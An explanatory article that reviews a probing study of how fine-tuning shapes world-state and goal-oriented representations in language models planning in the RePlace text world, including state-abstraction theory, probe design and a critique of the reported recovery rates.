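# What probing shows about world representations in fine-tuned language models

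## What are world models, probes and state abstractions?

In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (NeurIPS 2024), Li, Cao and Cheung studied language models that plan in a small text world of objects and containers. They found that training a model further on the planning task strengthened the information needed to reach the goal, while most other facts about the world stayed hard to recover from the model's internal numbers. Their findings bear on whether language models contain "world models", a question on which earlier studies had reached conflicting results.

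### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, each layer computes a long list of numbers, a vector called the hidden state. The model predicts the next token from the hidden states at the last position. Nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers in advance, so a researcher has to test whether they encode a particular fact about the situation in the text.

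The usual test is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's hidden states. The researcher collects many hidden states, labels each with the true answer to a question about the situation (say, which container the agent is standing at), and trains the probe to predict the answer from the hidden state. If the probe beats chance on new examples, the hidden states carry information about the answer. Probes are small because a large enough classifier could compute the answer itself from any hidden state that preserved the input text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe probes as typically linear, sometimes with one or two hidden layers, and note that an extremely complex function would leave it unclear what anyone had learned about the network.

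A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. The probe gives the same result even if no later layer draws on that information. To test for use, researchers alter the hidden state so that it encodes a different fact, such as a different location for the agent, and check whether the model's output changes to match. Li, Cao and Cheung test whether information is recoverable, and write that they cannot ensure the models use it. Language models may hold information that they don't use. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Lepori and colleagues that representations a model forms from its prompt may not be accessible when it makes later predictions.

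The study uses two ways of preparing a model for a task. In in-context learning (ICL), the researcher puts a few solved examples into the prompt without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the researcher trains the model further on many example inputs with correct outputs, which changes the weights. Probing the same model after ICL and after SFT therefore shows how the extra training changed its hidden states. In a planning task, the correct outputs are actions, so SFT does not directly reward keeping information about the world beyond what helps produce those actions. How much of the world the hidden states retain is therefore an open question.

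### Two senses of "world model"

People use "world model" for two things. One is a representation of the world state, the full description of a situation at one moment. The other is knowledge of the world dynamics, the rules that determine which state follows from each action. Someone can have one without the other, for example by memorising a chess position without knowing how the pieces move, or by knowing the rules without having seen the board.

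Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model by state alone and leave the effects of actions to future work. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network tracks the robot's place on a simplified floor plan. This can count as a world model even if the network cannot simulate what turning left would do. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting for reward, a "model" normally covers the effects of actions as well. Li, Cao and Cheung follow that tradition and define a world model as one that both estimates the state and distils what is needed to predict future states.

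The meaning of "world model" is still unsettled. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) calls it "surprisingly ambiguous" and proposes a broad definition, a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Because any one of the three is enough, a system that tracks only the state meets Zhu's definition but not the one that Li, Cao and Cheung use. The same probing result can therefore count for or against "world models", depending on which definition is used.

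A record of the state can also be more or less complete. Li, Cao and Cheung open their argument with the example of a text that describes which objects are in which boxes. One representation of it records the location of every object, and another records only how many objects each box holds. The locations can be used to answer many questions, including what the boxes will contain after an instruction such as moving the key to Box C. The counts can be used to answer only questions about how many objects there are. Dropping the locations also loses the dynamics, because the counts alone are not enough to work out the new counts after the key moves to Box C. The key may have come from any other box that held an object, or it may have been in Box C already, in which case nothing changes.

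The shorter record is enough for a model that only ever has to count. Probing such a model for locations might find nothing, but that wouldn't show that it has no grasp of the situation. Nor would finding counts show that it represents the world in general, because both results depend on the task. Li, Cao and Cheung therefore use the theory of state abstraction to work out beforehand what each level of detail is useful for.

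### The decision problem

The theory starts from a decision problem with four parts, written $(S, A, T, R)$. $S$ is the set of possible world states and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ describes the world dynamics as the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s, a)$ is the immediate payoff for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Many authors add a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. When a language model plans in text, the state is the situation the text describes and the actions are the operations the model writes out.

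A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its action value $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The optimal action value is the best that any policy can achieve after that first action:

$$Q^*(s, a) = \max_\pi Q^\pi(s, a)$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ picks, in each state, the action with the highest $Q^*$.

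*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a revision of David Abel's 2020 doctoral thesis at Brown University, gives the example of a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. The floor is a grid of cells, and the agent can step forward, back, left or right. If the agent loses one point per step and stands in a row $d$ steps from the exit, then $Q^*$ for stepping forward is $-d$. For stepping sideways it is $-(d+1)$, because the step brings the agent no closer to the exit, and for stepping back it is $-(d+2)$, unless the agent is already against the rear wall. None of these values depends on how far left or right the agent is.

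### Three abstractions

A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps each world state to an abstract state, and may map several world states to the same one. For example, $\phi$ could map object locations to the number of objects in each box, so every arrangement with two objects in Box A and one in Box B would become the same abstract state. An abstraction's uses depend on which states it merges.

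*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that one can interpret a neural network's internal features as a state abstraction, with the remaining layers estimating values from them. This interpretation fits only loosely, because two different texts will almost never produce exactly the same vector. In practice, the question becomes which facts a probe can recover from the vector.

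Li, Cao and Cheung use three kinds of abstraction. Each has a condition that must hold whenever the abstraction merges two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ (so that $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$).

**Dynamics-preserving abstraction** (the paper's "world-irrelevant"). For every action $a$ and every abstract state $x$:

$$R(s_1, a) = R(s_2, a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(x)} T(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(x)} T(s' \mid s_2, a)$$

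Each sum is the probability of landing in any of the world states that $\phi$ merges into $x$. For each action, merged states must therefore give the same reward and lead to each abstract state with the same probability. Such an abstraction keeps enough information to predict rewards and future abstract states any number of steps ahead, but loses details that affect neither. In the hallway, an abstraction that records only the row meets the condition, and it reduces a hallway five cells wide and twenty long from a hundred states to twenty. The agent's sideways position can't be recovered from the row, so even an abstraction that meets the condition need not be a complete picture of the world.

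**Value-preserving abstraction** (the paper's "$Q^*$-irrelevant"). For every action $a$:

$$Q^*(s_1, a) = Q^*(s_2, a)$$

This abstraction keeps the best long-run result of every action, good or bad, so an agent can still rank its options and tell how much worse a mistake would be. But it can lose the ability to predict what happens next. Abel's thesis shows this with a version of the hallway that merges the cells of one row into a single abstract state and leaves all the other cells separate. The values still match because they depend only on the row, so the agent can tell exactly how far away the exit is. But it can't predict which cell a step forward from the merged row leads to, because that depends on the starting column, which the abstraction discards.

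**Policy-preserving abstraction** (the paper's "$\pi^*$-irrelevant"). Only the best action has to match:

$$\pi^*(s_1) = \pi^*(s_2)$$

This abstraction keeps the best next move but can lose how good that move is, how much worse the others are and how far away the goal is. Forward is the best move everywhere in the hallway, so every position there can be grouped into one abstract state.

The value-preserving and policy-preserving abstractions are the "goal-oriented" ones, since both are tied to a particular reward. They differ in what they retain about bad choices. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman built a small grid world in which the agent can always take an extra action that never helps and whose penalty rises with a variable called Color. An abstraction that preserves all the values has to keep Color, because the value of the extra action depends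 on it, but one that preserves only the best action can drop it.

The same paper found a weakness in policy-preserving abstractions. If we treat the abstract states as a new, smaller decision problem and solve it, the solution is also optimal in the original problem when the abstraction preserves dynamics or values, but it may not be when the abstraction preserves only the policy. A policy-preserving abstraction retains the best actions for the current goal but is a poor basis for working out a new policy.

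### From finest to coarsest

The scheme goes back to *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006). An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision problem of the kind described above. Li, Walsh and Littman brought earlier proposals into one framework of five abstraction types and proved that the types form an order, in which any abstraction that meets a finer condition also meets all the coarser ones. The three types that matter here are, from finest to coarsest, dynamics-preserving, value-preserving and policy-preserving. The unabstracted world state is finer than all of them.

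If two states satisfy the dynamics-preserving condition, their immediate rewards are equal, so their values are equal when only one step remains. With more steps remaining, the value of an action is its reward plus the best value obtainable from wherever it leads, and both states lead to the same abstract states with the same probabilities. Their values therefore stay equal as steps are added one at a time, which gives equal $Q^*$. If every action has the same $Q^*$ in both states, the best action is also the same, provided the agent breaks ties consistently. Neither implication holds in reverse, as the hallway with one merged row and the hallway collapsed to a point show.

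In their original five-part order, Li, Walsh and Littman placed abstractions that preserve the value of every policy between the dynamics-preserving and value-preserving types. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) shows that this step fails for policies that respond to details the abstraction ignores. The order of the three types in the probing study does not depend on this step, because an optimal policy does not need those details.

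If a probe recovers the best next action from a hidden state, that doesn't show which of the three levels of abstraction the model represents, because all three contain that action. To provide evidence of a richer representation, a probe has to recover facts that only the finer abstractions keep, such as the location of a distant object that the plan doesn't involve.

Exact conditions like these also limit where researchers can run such a test. Congeduti and Oliehoek (2022) observe in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* that in most real problems few states, if any, have exactly the same rewards and transitions. But in a small artificial world, a researcher can derive each abstraction by hand.

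### Why the names mislead

Li, Walsh and Littman called the finest of their five types of state abstraction "model-irrelevance". Li, Cao and Cheung renamed it "world-irrelevant" to avoid confusion between world models and language models. This type of abstraction preserves the world's dynamics, but the new name can be misread as referring to information that has nothing to do with the world.

An "X-irrelevant" abstraction ignores only differences between states that are irrelevant to X, so it preserves X. This usage fits the older question of which variables an agent can safely ignore, which Jong and Stone raise in the title of *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of an abstraction that groups views of a room by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignores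 the wallpaper.

Li, Cao and Cheung report that "world-irrelevant" abstractions are mostly absent from their models' hidden states, meaning that the probes could recover little of the information needed to predict how the world changes.

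## How did the experiment tell knowledge of the world from knowledge of the goal?

Probes can distinguish the three abstractions only in a task where each one contains different facts. If choosing the right action required knowing where every object was, a probe would recover the locations whether the model had learned a general picture of the world or only what it needed to act. Li, Cao and Cheung suspect that the board game Othello has this problem, so they designed a new task, RePlace, in which each abstraction has its own set of facts.

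### The task

In RePlace, the language model acts as an agent standing at one of a row of containers that hold objects. The prompt describes where everything is and where it should end up, and the model has to write the actions that lead from one to the other. The agent can move one step left or right within the row, grab an object from the container it is standing at, or put an object it holds into that container. It can hold several objects at once.

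RePlace draws on the gripper problem from planning research and on a seven-box task from Kim and Schuster's *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). The text in that task lists what each box holds, describes objects being added, removed or moved between boxes, and asks for the contents of one box. Kim and Schuster had reanalysed an earlier probing test and found that shortcuts worked on it, because most of the containers either kept their starting contents or ended up empty. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases but in 3.1% of the others. RePlace keeps the movable objects and adds a goal.

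As a decision problem, RePlace has states that consist of the current situation and the target situation. An action always has the same result in the same state, and it changes only the current situation. An action that achieves the target earns a reward of $r$, any other legal action receives a penalty of $r$, and an illegal action receives a penalty of $r + r'$. Li, Cao and Cheung don't assign values to $r$ and $r'$ because they consider language models insensitive to exact numbers in a prompt. They add that the best actions are the same for any positive values. They use the rewards only to define the optimal plan, not to train the models.

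The experiment used two generated datasets, each with 50,000 training examples and 1,000 each for validation and testing. One of them, Gripper, uses the row of containers, with plans of two to six actions. A quarter of its examples are plain descriptions. Another quarter use rarer nouns, more varied phrasing, and irrelevant colours and sizes. The rest leave out what the agent should be holding at the end, so the model has to infer it. Half of these also list actions the agent has already taken, so the model has to work out the current situation too.

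Cook sets the problem in a two-by-three grid of rooms, where the agent walks north, south, east or west and takes or drops ingredients such as fried diced pork. Li, Cao and Cheung built it with TextWorld, a generator of text games. TextWorld normally describes the new situation after each action, but they removed this feedback because it would have made tracking the world trivial.

### A worked example

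One of their examples has five containers:

| Position | Container | Contents at the start | Target contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bucket A | car, key | car |
| 2 | Basket A | creature, letter | creature |
| 3 | Basket B | beer | nothing |
| 4 | Crate A | coat | beer, coat |
| 5 | Basket C | crown | crown |

In the prompt, the agent is at Basket B and then moves left, so it is now at Basket A. The key and the letter don't appear in the target, which under the task's instructions means the agent should be holding them at the end.

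The next action is to grab the letter. The agent then steps left and grabs the key, takes two steps right and grabs the beer, then steps right again and puts the beer in Crate A. The objects it handles are at distances 0, −1, +1 and +2 from its current position, and Li, Cao and Cheung call these its subgoals. The plan takes eight actions if each step counts as one, which is more than the stated maximum for Gripper, so the example may be only an illustration. Fetching the key first and picking up the letter on the way back would also take eight actions. The label "grab the letter" therefore depends on a tie-breaking rule, which here favours the object within reach.

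Small changes to the example show how the levels come apart.

Swapping the names of Bucket A and Crate A, while leaving the contents of each position as they were, changes the full world state because it includes the names. But all three abstractions stay the same, because no action changes a name or depends on one (the model writes "grab" and "put" without naming a container).

With the original names restored, swapping the coat and the crown in both the current situation and the target changes the dynamics-preserving state, because that state records where every object is. But the agent never has to touch either object, so the value of every action and the best next action stay the same. A model that tracked only its goal could represent the two situations identically.

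In the last change, the coat and crown are back and the beer's destination becomes Basket C. The final subgoal becomes +3 and the plan grows by one step, which changes the value-preserving state. The next action is still to grab the letter, so the policy-preserving state doesn't change.

### Which facts belong to which level

Li, Cao and Cheung break each state into predicates, which are elementary kinds of fact such as the agent's location or the objects it holds. They then assign the predicates to the levels as follows, with their own names in brackets:

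| Predicate | Value in the example | World state | Dynamics-preserving | Value-preserving | Policy-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container names (boxName) | Bucket A, Basket A, … | yes | | | |
| Current object locations (store, current) | car and key in 1, … | yes | yes | | |
| Target object locations (store, target) | car in 1, … | yes | yes | | |
| Objects to hold at the end (held, target) | key, letter | yes | yes | | |
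| Agent's location (agentLoc) | 2 | yes | yes | yes | |
| Objects held now (held, current) | none | yes | yes | yes | |
| Objects within reach (nearby) | creature, letter | | | yes | |
| Containers to visit (subgoal) | 0, −1, +1, +2 | | | yes | |
| Next object to handle (nextObj) | letter | | | yes | yes |
| Where that object is (nextObjDirect) | in the nearby container | | | | yes |

Even where there is a blank, the level may still contain the information indirectly. Anyone who knows the locations of the agent and every object can work out which objects are within reach, but the probes test for that result as a separate fact.

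The agent's location and the objects it is currently holding belong to both general and goal-oriented levels, because an agent needs this information to predict what its actions will do and to know which actions are legal. Recovering it from a hidden state therefore doesn't show which kind of representation the model has, so the test depends on the other rows.

The value-preserving list is slightly too short to meet the exact condition. Suppose the goal in the original example were changed so that the agent must finish with the beer in its hands and the key in Crate A. The plan still starts with the letter and visits the same containers in the same order, so every predicate on the list keeps its value. But stepping right first now adds two actions to the total instead of one. In the original problem, the agent can deliver the beer and then collect the letter and the key on its way left. In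 the new problem, it has to go left for the key and then carry it back to Crate A. The proof in the paper's appendix doesn't cover such cases because it assumes that every legal mistake adds the same number of actions. A strictly value-preserving abstraction would have to keep some information about where distant objects need to go, but it could still ignore the coat and the crown, so it would still differ from the dynamics-preserving level.

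### The models

To measure the effect of fine-tuning, Li, Cao and Cheung compared two versions each of Meta's Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, and of Mistral 7B (7B means seven billion parameters). One version had two solved examples in its prompt. The other went through supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. To avoid altering the models' representations too much, the researchers used only 10,000 of the 50,000 training examples, once each, in 1,250 updates of eight examples.

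In a second comparison, on Gripper only, Li, Cao and Cheung tested the effect of stronger pre-training, the general training a model gets before it is adapted to a task. They used Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, and two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, all prompted with solved examples. They also tested a fine-tuned version of the larger Phi-3 model. The paper calls this larger model "Phi3-17b", but the link in the appendix leads to Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters according to Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024). As a baseline for both datasets, they trained a six-layer transformer of Pythia-70m's design on RePlace without pre-training.

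### The probes

Each probe reads the hidden state at the last token, and its label comes from the true state at that moment. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later probed the same position in the boxes task, with separate probes for the whole world and for the one box in question.

Li, Cao and Cheung tried the last layer, the sixth from the end and the twelfth from the end, and chose the sixth from the end because it gave the best overall results on validation data. In the six-layer transformer that would be the first layer, and they don't report choosing a layer separately for that model.

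The probes have two layers, following *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which found that two-layer probes could read an Othello board from a network's hidden states much more accurately than linear ones. In RePlace, one-layer probes also did worse on some predicates, and adding a third layer did not improve the results. The probes' inner layer has 8,600 units, and a hidden state in Phi-3-medium has 5,120 numbers, so the first layer of a probe on that model needs about 44 million weights. When a probe that large succeeds, it could be doing some of the computation itself.

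The possible answers for the agent's location, the subgoals and the direction of the next object are the same in every example, so the probe needs only the hidden state. Questions about particular objects are harder to set up because the objects change between examples. To predict whether the letter is in container 2, for example, the probe also needs an input that identifies the letter. Li, Cao and Cheung join the hidden state to an embedding of the object, a vector that represents it, and do the same for container names.

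They considered two kinds of object embedding. One averages the model's fixed vectors for the tokens in the object's name, which are the same in every prompt. The other averages the hidden states at the places where the prompt mentions the object. These hidden states can contain much more information, because when the model reaches "letter" it has already processed which basket the sentence is about. A probe might then find the answer in the embedding without using the last token.

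To choose between fixed word vectors and hidden states from the mentions as embeddings, Li, Cao and Cheung trained one probe on the embedding alone and another on the embedding together with the last token's hidden state. For each predicate, they kept the kind of embedding whose score improved most when they added the last token's hidden state. This led them to use fixed word vectors for container names, object locations, held objects and the next object to handle, and hidden states from the mentions for the objects within reach.

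The idea comes from *Conditional probing* (2021), in which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues train the same pair of probes and subtract one score from the other to measure what a representation adds to a baseline. They report that difference as their result, whereas Li, Cao and Cheung use it only to select the embedding and then report the score of the probe that has both inputs.

### The recovery rate

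Raw scores for different predicates are hard to compare because some facts are easier to guess than others. Li, Cao and Cheung therefore rescale each score $x$ against the score $\beta$ of a random guesser that picks each answer as often as it occurs in the data:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\max(x - \beta,\, 0)}{1 - \beta} \times 100$$

A recovery rate of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing, and 100 means its score is perfect. Suppose the agent is at each of five containers equally often, so guessing scores 0.2. A probe that scores 0.6 has a recovery rate of (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 × 100 = 50. If guessing scored 0.5, the same probe score would give a recovery rate of 20.

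For most predicates, the raw score $x$ is the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. For object locations, held objects and objects within reach, $x$ is the share of exact matches. A probe that correctly places the creature in Basket A but misses the letter that is also there gets no credit for that container.

Each level's score is the unweighted average of its predicates' recovery rates. The agent's location is a predicate in the full world state, the dynamics-preserving level and the value-preserving level, so its recovery rate raises or lowers all three scores together.

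## What did the probes find, and how much do the numbers show?

With two solved examples in its prompt, Llama 2 13B reached the target situation in 3.07% of Gripper problems and found a shortest plan in 0.19%. After supervised fine-tuning, those figures rose to 88.30% and 84.02%. Li, Cao and Cheung measured the model's planning performance before probing it, because we would learn little about how a model plans from the hidden states of one that can't.

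### Before and after fine-tuning

These are the recovery rates for the same model on Gripper:

| Predicate | Prompted (ICL) | Fine-tuned (SFT) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the next object is (nextObjDirect) | 17.5 | 91.7 |
| Next object to handle (nextObj) | 11.6 | 79.6 |
| Containers to visit (subgoal) | 0.0 | 58.7 |
| Objects within reach (nearby) | 44.0 | 90.9 |
| Agent's location (agentLoc) | 16.8 | 97.5 |
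| Objects held now (held, current) | 32.0 | 29.2 |
| Current object locations (store, current) | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| Target object locations (store, target) | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| Objects to hold at the end (held, target) | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Container names (boxName) | 21.1 | 18.0 |

After fine-tuning, the probes could recover most of what the model needed for its next action. They could also recover part of the plan beyond it, though they made many errors on the containers to visit, scoring 58.7. Scores for object locations stayed close to what guessing would give. The pattern was the same on Cook, where the score for the agent's location rose from 16.5 to 99.1 and the score for current object locations rose from 6.6 to 10.1. Li, Cao and Cheung trained each of these probes three times and got similar scores, but this doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the fine-tuning were repeated.

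The averages for each level need more careful interpretation. The table below shows them for Llama 3 8B, with and without the agent's location. The averages in the "fine-tuned" column come from the paper, and the rest follow from its scores for individual predicates.

| Level | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Prompted, without agent's location | Fine-tuned, without agent's location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
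| World state | 16.4 | 28.5 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| Dynamics-preserving | 14.9 | 30.6 | 13.5 | 13.6 |
| Value-preserving | 26.6 | 73.0 | 28.1 | 66.6 |
| Policy-preserving | 26.7 | 87.8 | 26.7 | 87.8 |

Fine-tuning doubled the dynamics-preserving average, but nearly all of the increase comes from the agent's location. The model needs the location for its goal anyway, so the increase is weak evidence that it also learned more about the world in general. Without that predicate, the dynamics-preserving average barely changes, while the value-preserving average still more than doubles. The individual scores therefore support the paper's conclusion better than its averages do.

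One weakness of the comparison is that the prompted model's input included two solved examples, with their own containers and objects, before the problem. Some of its low scores could come from this longer prompt. Li, Cao and Cheung give no scores for the original models without examples.

### Does better pre-training have the same effect?

The evidence on pre-training comes mainly from Phi-3-medium, which solved 18.8% of Gripper problems from a prompt alone. No other prompted model in the paper's planning results solved more than 10.4%. The probes of Phi-3-medium recovered the agent's location at 75.7 and the direction of the next object at 59.7, compared with 3.7 and 15.1 for the tiny Pythia-70m. They recovered current object locations at 8.3 for Phi-3-medium and 6.2 for Pythia-70m. Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that better pre-training, like fine-tuning, mainly strengthens goal-oriented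 information.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on fine-tuning. The models differ in size, design and training data, so no single cause explains the differences between them. Container names, which don't matter for the goal, were also easier to recover from the Phi-3 models. The score was 17.8 for Pythia-70m, 31.4 for the smaller Phi-3 model and 39.6 for Phi-3-medium.

The scores also don't follow planning ability closely. Prompted Mistral 7B solved 2.1% of the problems, but its value-preserving average works out to 37.3, almost the same as Phi-3-medium's 38.5. A model can evidently have a fair amount of goal-related information in its hidden states and still fail to plan.

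### Two controls

Li, Cao and Cheung also changed the task to see whether the hidden states would change with it. In Gripper, an object's colour never matters. In the new version, the target situation gives each object a colour, and the agent can paint any object within reach a different colour. The agent can paint a letter red, for example, only if the letter is within reach and not already red, so the model has to track both conditions. The researchers call this combined predicate nearNotColor.

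The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 13B on the original task and another on the colour version. The recovery rate for nearNotColor was 0 in the first model and 37.7 in the second. For the objects' colours, it was 0 and 1.9. So the second model's hidden states contained the fact needed for the painting rule, but hardly any of the more general information behind it. This is good evidence for the paper's view because the fact is useful only in the colour version. The test is imperfect, though, because the second model was also trained on painting actions and on prompts with target colours.

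In the other control, Li, Cao and Cheung tested whether more varied experience would produce a more general representation by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on plans that included random legal moves that didn't help reach the goal. The dynamics-preserving average fell from 30.6 to 27.4, the value-preserving average from 73.0 to 63.3 and the policy-preserving average from 87.8 to 72.1. The last two falls are unsurprising, because the model was now imitating worse plans.

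The small fall in the dynamics-preserving average is harder to interpret. A 16-point drop in the score for the agent's location would produce it even if nothing else changed, and the paper gives no scores for individual predicates here. Li, Cao and Cheung found no sign that random moves help, but they ran this control only once, with one model and one way of adding the moves. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) reports some benefits from random-walk training in other planning tasks.

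### Missing from the last position, but not from the model

All the scores so far come from probes that read the hidden state at the last token. In a further test on the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, Li, Cao and Cheung gave the probes the hidden states at the tokens that mention each object or container:

| Predicate | Mentions only | Mentions and last token |
|---|---|---|
| Container names | 100.0 | 100.0 |
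| Current object locations | 95.7 | 93.3 |
| Target object locations | 95.2 | 93.0 |
| Objects within reach | 42.5 | 92.1 |

The object locations that seemed to be absent are missing only from the last position and are almost fully recoverable from earlier tokens. A transformer doesn't have to fit all its information into its last hidden state, because attention lets it retrieve information from earlier positions when needed.

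Other studies have traced this process. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a mechanism in which a model stores information at certain tokens of a story before it reaches the question. A later token then uses attention to find and retrieve the relevant information. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested a model on questions such as which box the medicine was in. Blocking the last position from attending to the question's word for the object, in the relevant layers, reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. Also blocking attention to the token after that word reduced it to 6%.

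Tang and colleagues found a similar division in the boxes task. At the last token of CodeLlama 13B, their probes classified whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance was about 50%. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30% accuracy on the objects that the text mentioned, where chance was about 12%. They had not fine-tuned the model on this task, so the last position may commonly contain only what the next words require, even in language models that were not trained on a goal.

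Li, Cao and Cheung answer that their claim concerns decoding, the stage at which the model produces its actions. They chose the last hidden state because the model predicts the next action from it, and they describe the general information as "suppressed" there. This is a fair defence of the claim about decoding, but it doesn't justify the broader claim that the model has discarded the information, because the model can still use the earlier tokens when it produces its next action.

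Earlier studies may also disagree partly because they probed different tokens. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) reported in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* that a probe could recover the state of a described world. They mostly probed the tokens that mention each object. In a task about beakers of coloured liquid, their probe got the full contents of a beaker right about 75% of the time from the words that first described it. From words describing a different beaker, it barely beat a 32.4% baseline that ignored the language model. Li, Cao and Cheung explain the conflicting results by which facts each task required, but the choice of token could matter as much.

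### Old locations or new ones?

The experiment's design gives reason to doubt that the score of 95.7 shows the model keeping an up-to-date map of every object at the earlier tokens. In models like Llama 2, a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the tokens that describe the starting situation can't reflect later actions. Most objects also never move, so a probe that reported every object's starting place would be right most of the time. In the first sample problem in the paper's appendix, for example, the agent has to pick up two objects and leave the other six where they are.

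The high score therefore doesn't show that the model tracks updated locations. This is an inference from the set-up, since Li, Cao and Cheung don't report separate scores for objects that have moved.

Li, Nye and Andreas did include a check of this kind. In their beaker task, a baseline that assumed no change was right for 62.7% of beakers, so a score of 75% was a real but modest improvement. Unlike Llama 2, their models have an encoder that reads the whole text in both directions, so its representation of the words that first describe a beaker can reflect what happens to that beaker later.

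To look for updated contents directly, Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the last-layer hidden states at the box numbers in instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1". In CodeLlama 13B, the probes identified 29% of the objects that were in the box at that point, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were actually there. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant descriptions and instructions when the question comes, rather than updating a representation of the world as they read. If the RePlace models work in the same way, their hidden states at earlier tokens contain the information needed to work out the current state, but not the current state itself.

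A "no change" baseline is an example of a broader safeguard. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) recommends comparing every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well simple features of the input already predict the answer, and the ceiling is the best that anyone could do from the whole input. The recovery rate also uses a floor and a ceiling, but its floor is only random guessing. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies of language models using a floor based on the text. Some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others. For current object locations in RePlace, a suitable floor would be the score from assuming that nothing has moved.

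### Unlike inputs in the headline scores

The paper's seemingly clearest result, the contrast between current object locations (7.8) and objects within reach (90.9), depends on the two probes having different inputs. The first used fixed word vectors, and the second used the hidden states at the objects' mentions. When both used the mentions, they scored 93.3 and 92.1.

Li, Cao and Cheung reply that the relevant measure is how much the last hidden state adds to what the mentions provide. It adds about 50 points for objects within reach and nothing for object locations. They infer that the model combines the objects' locations with its own location to compute what is within reach, and then drops the locations from the last position.

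The reply is right about objects within reach, though it also means that about half of the headline score came from the mentions. For object locations it proves less. On the measure that Hewitt and colleagues devised, a baseline of 95.7 leaves at most 4.3 points to gain, so the last hidden state would add almost nothing even if it contained a complete copy of the locations. (The small drop to 93.3 doesn't mean that information disappeared, because a probe could ignore the extra input. It probably reflects imperfect training.)

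The evidence that the last position lacks the locations is therefore the original score of 7.8, with fixed word vectors. An inability to look up objects from their word vectors is an unlikely explanation for that low score, because the probe for the next object to handle also used word vectors and scored 79.6. Li, Cao and Cheung trained and scored the probe for container names in the same way, and it reached only 18.0. Comparing these last two probes is much fairer than comparing object locations with objects within reach, and the goal-related fact still scores far higher.

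### Objects in the agent's hands

Li, Cao and Cheung report that the probes successfully recovered the agent's location, the objects within reach and the objects currently held. They take this as a sign that the model has captured the rules about which actions are legal. The scores for held objects don't support this. On Gripper, they are between 27.4 and 33.1 for every model, and Pythia-70m and prompted Phi-3-medium both score 28.7. In Llama 2 13B, the score fell slightly with fine-tuning, from 32.0 to 29.2, while the share of its predictions that obeyed the rules rose from 62.4% to 96.5%.

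A score that stays the same across such different models may come from the data. Suppose the agent's hands are empty in a share $p$ of the examples. A probe that always answers "nothing" is then right in a share $p$ of cases. A random guesser that answers "nothing" equally often, and is almost never right otherwise, is correct in a share $p^2$. As a fraction of 1, the probe's recovery rate is

$$\frac{p - p^2}{1 - p^2} = \frac{p}{1 + p}$$

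which is 0.30, or 30 on the paper's scale, when $p$ is about 0.43. Li, Cao and Cheung don't report how often the agent's hands are empty, so this is only a possible explanation. But it shows that a probe could score 30 without reading anything from the hidden state.

The fine-tuned model still needs some information about what it holds, or it would try to put down objects it doesn't have. It may get this from its earlier "grab" actions. It may also need only to represent whether the next object is already in its hands. The probes for the next object's location, which include "in its hands" as a possible answer, scored 91.7.

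### Does the model use what the probes read?

Li, Cao and Cheung did not alter hidden states to test whether the model relied on them, but Li, Nye and Andreas did in their 2021 study. They took two texts, each describing a different beaker being emptied, and copied the hidden states for one beaker's description from the second text into the first. If the model relied on those hidden states, it should then have treated both beakers as empty. 75.4% of the instructions that the model T5 then wrote were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unaltered texts.

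Tang and colleagues show that a probe can mislead without such a test. In instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", their probes could detect the removal at both the word "jar" and the box number, and were more accurate at the box number. But erasing the signal at the box number did not change whether the model listed the removed object, while erasing it at the object's name, in the earlier layers, made the model list the object again. The model was therefore relying on the signal at the object's name, even though the probes were less accurate there.

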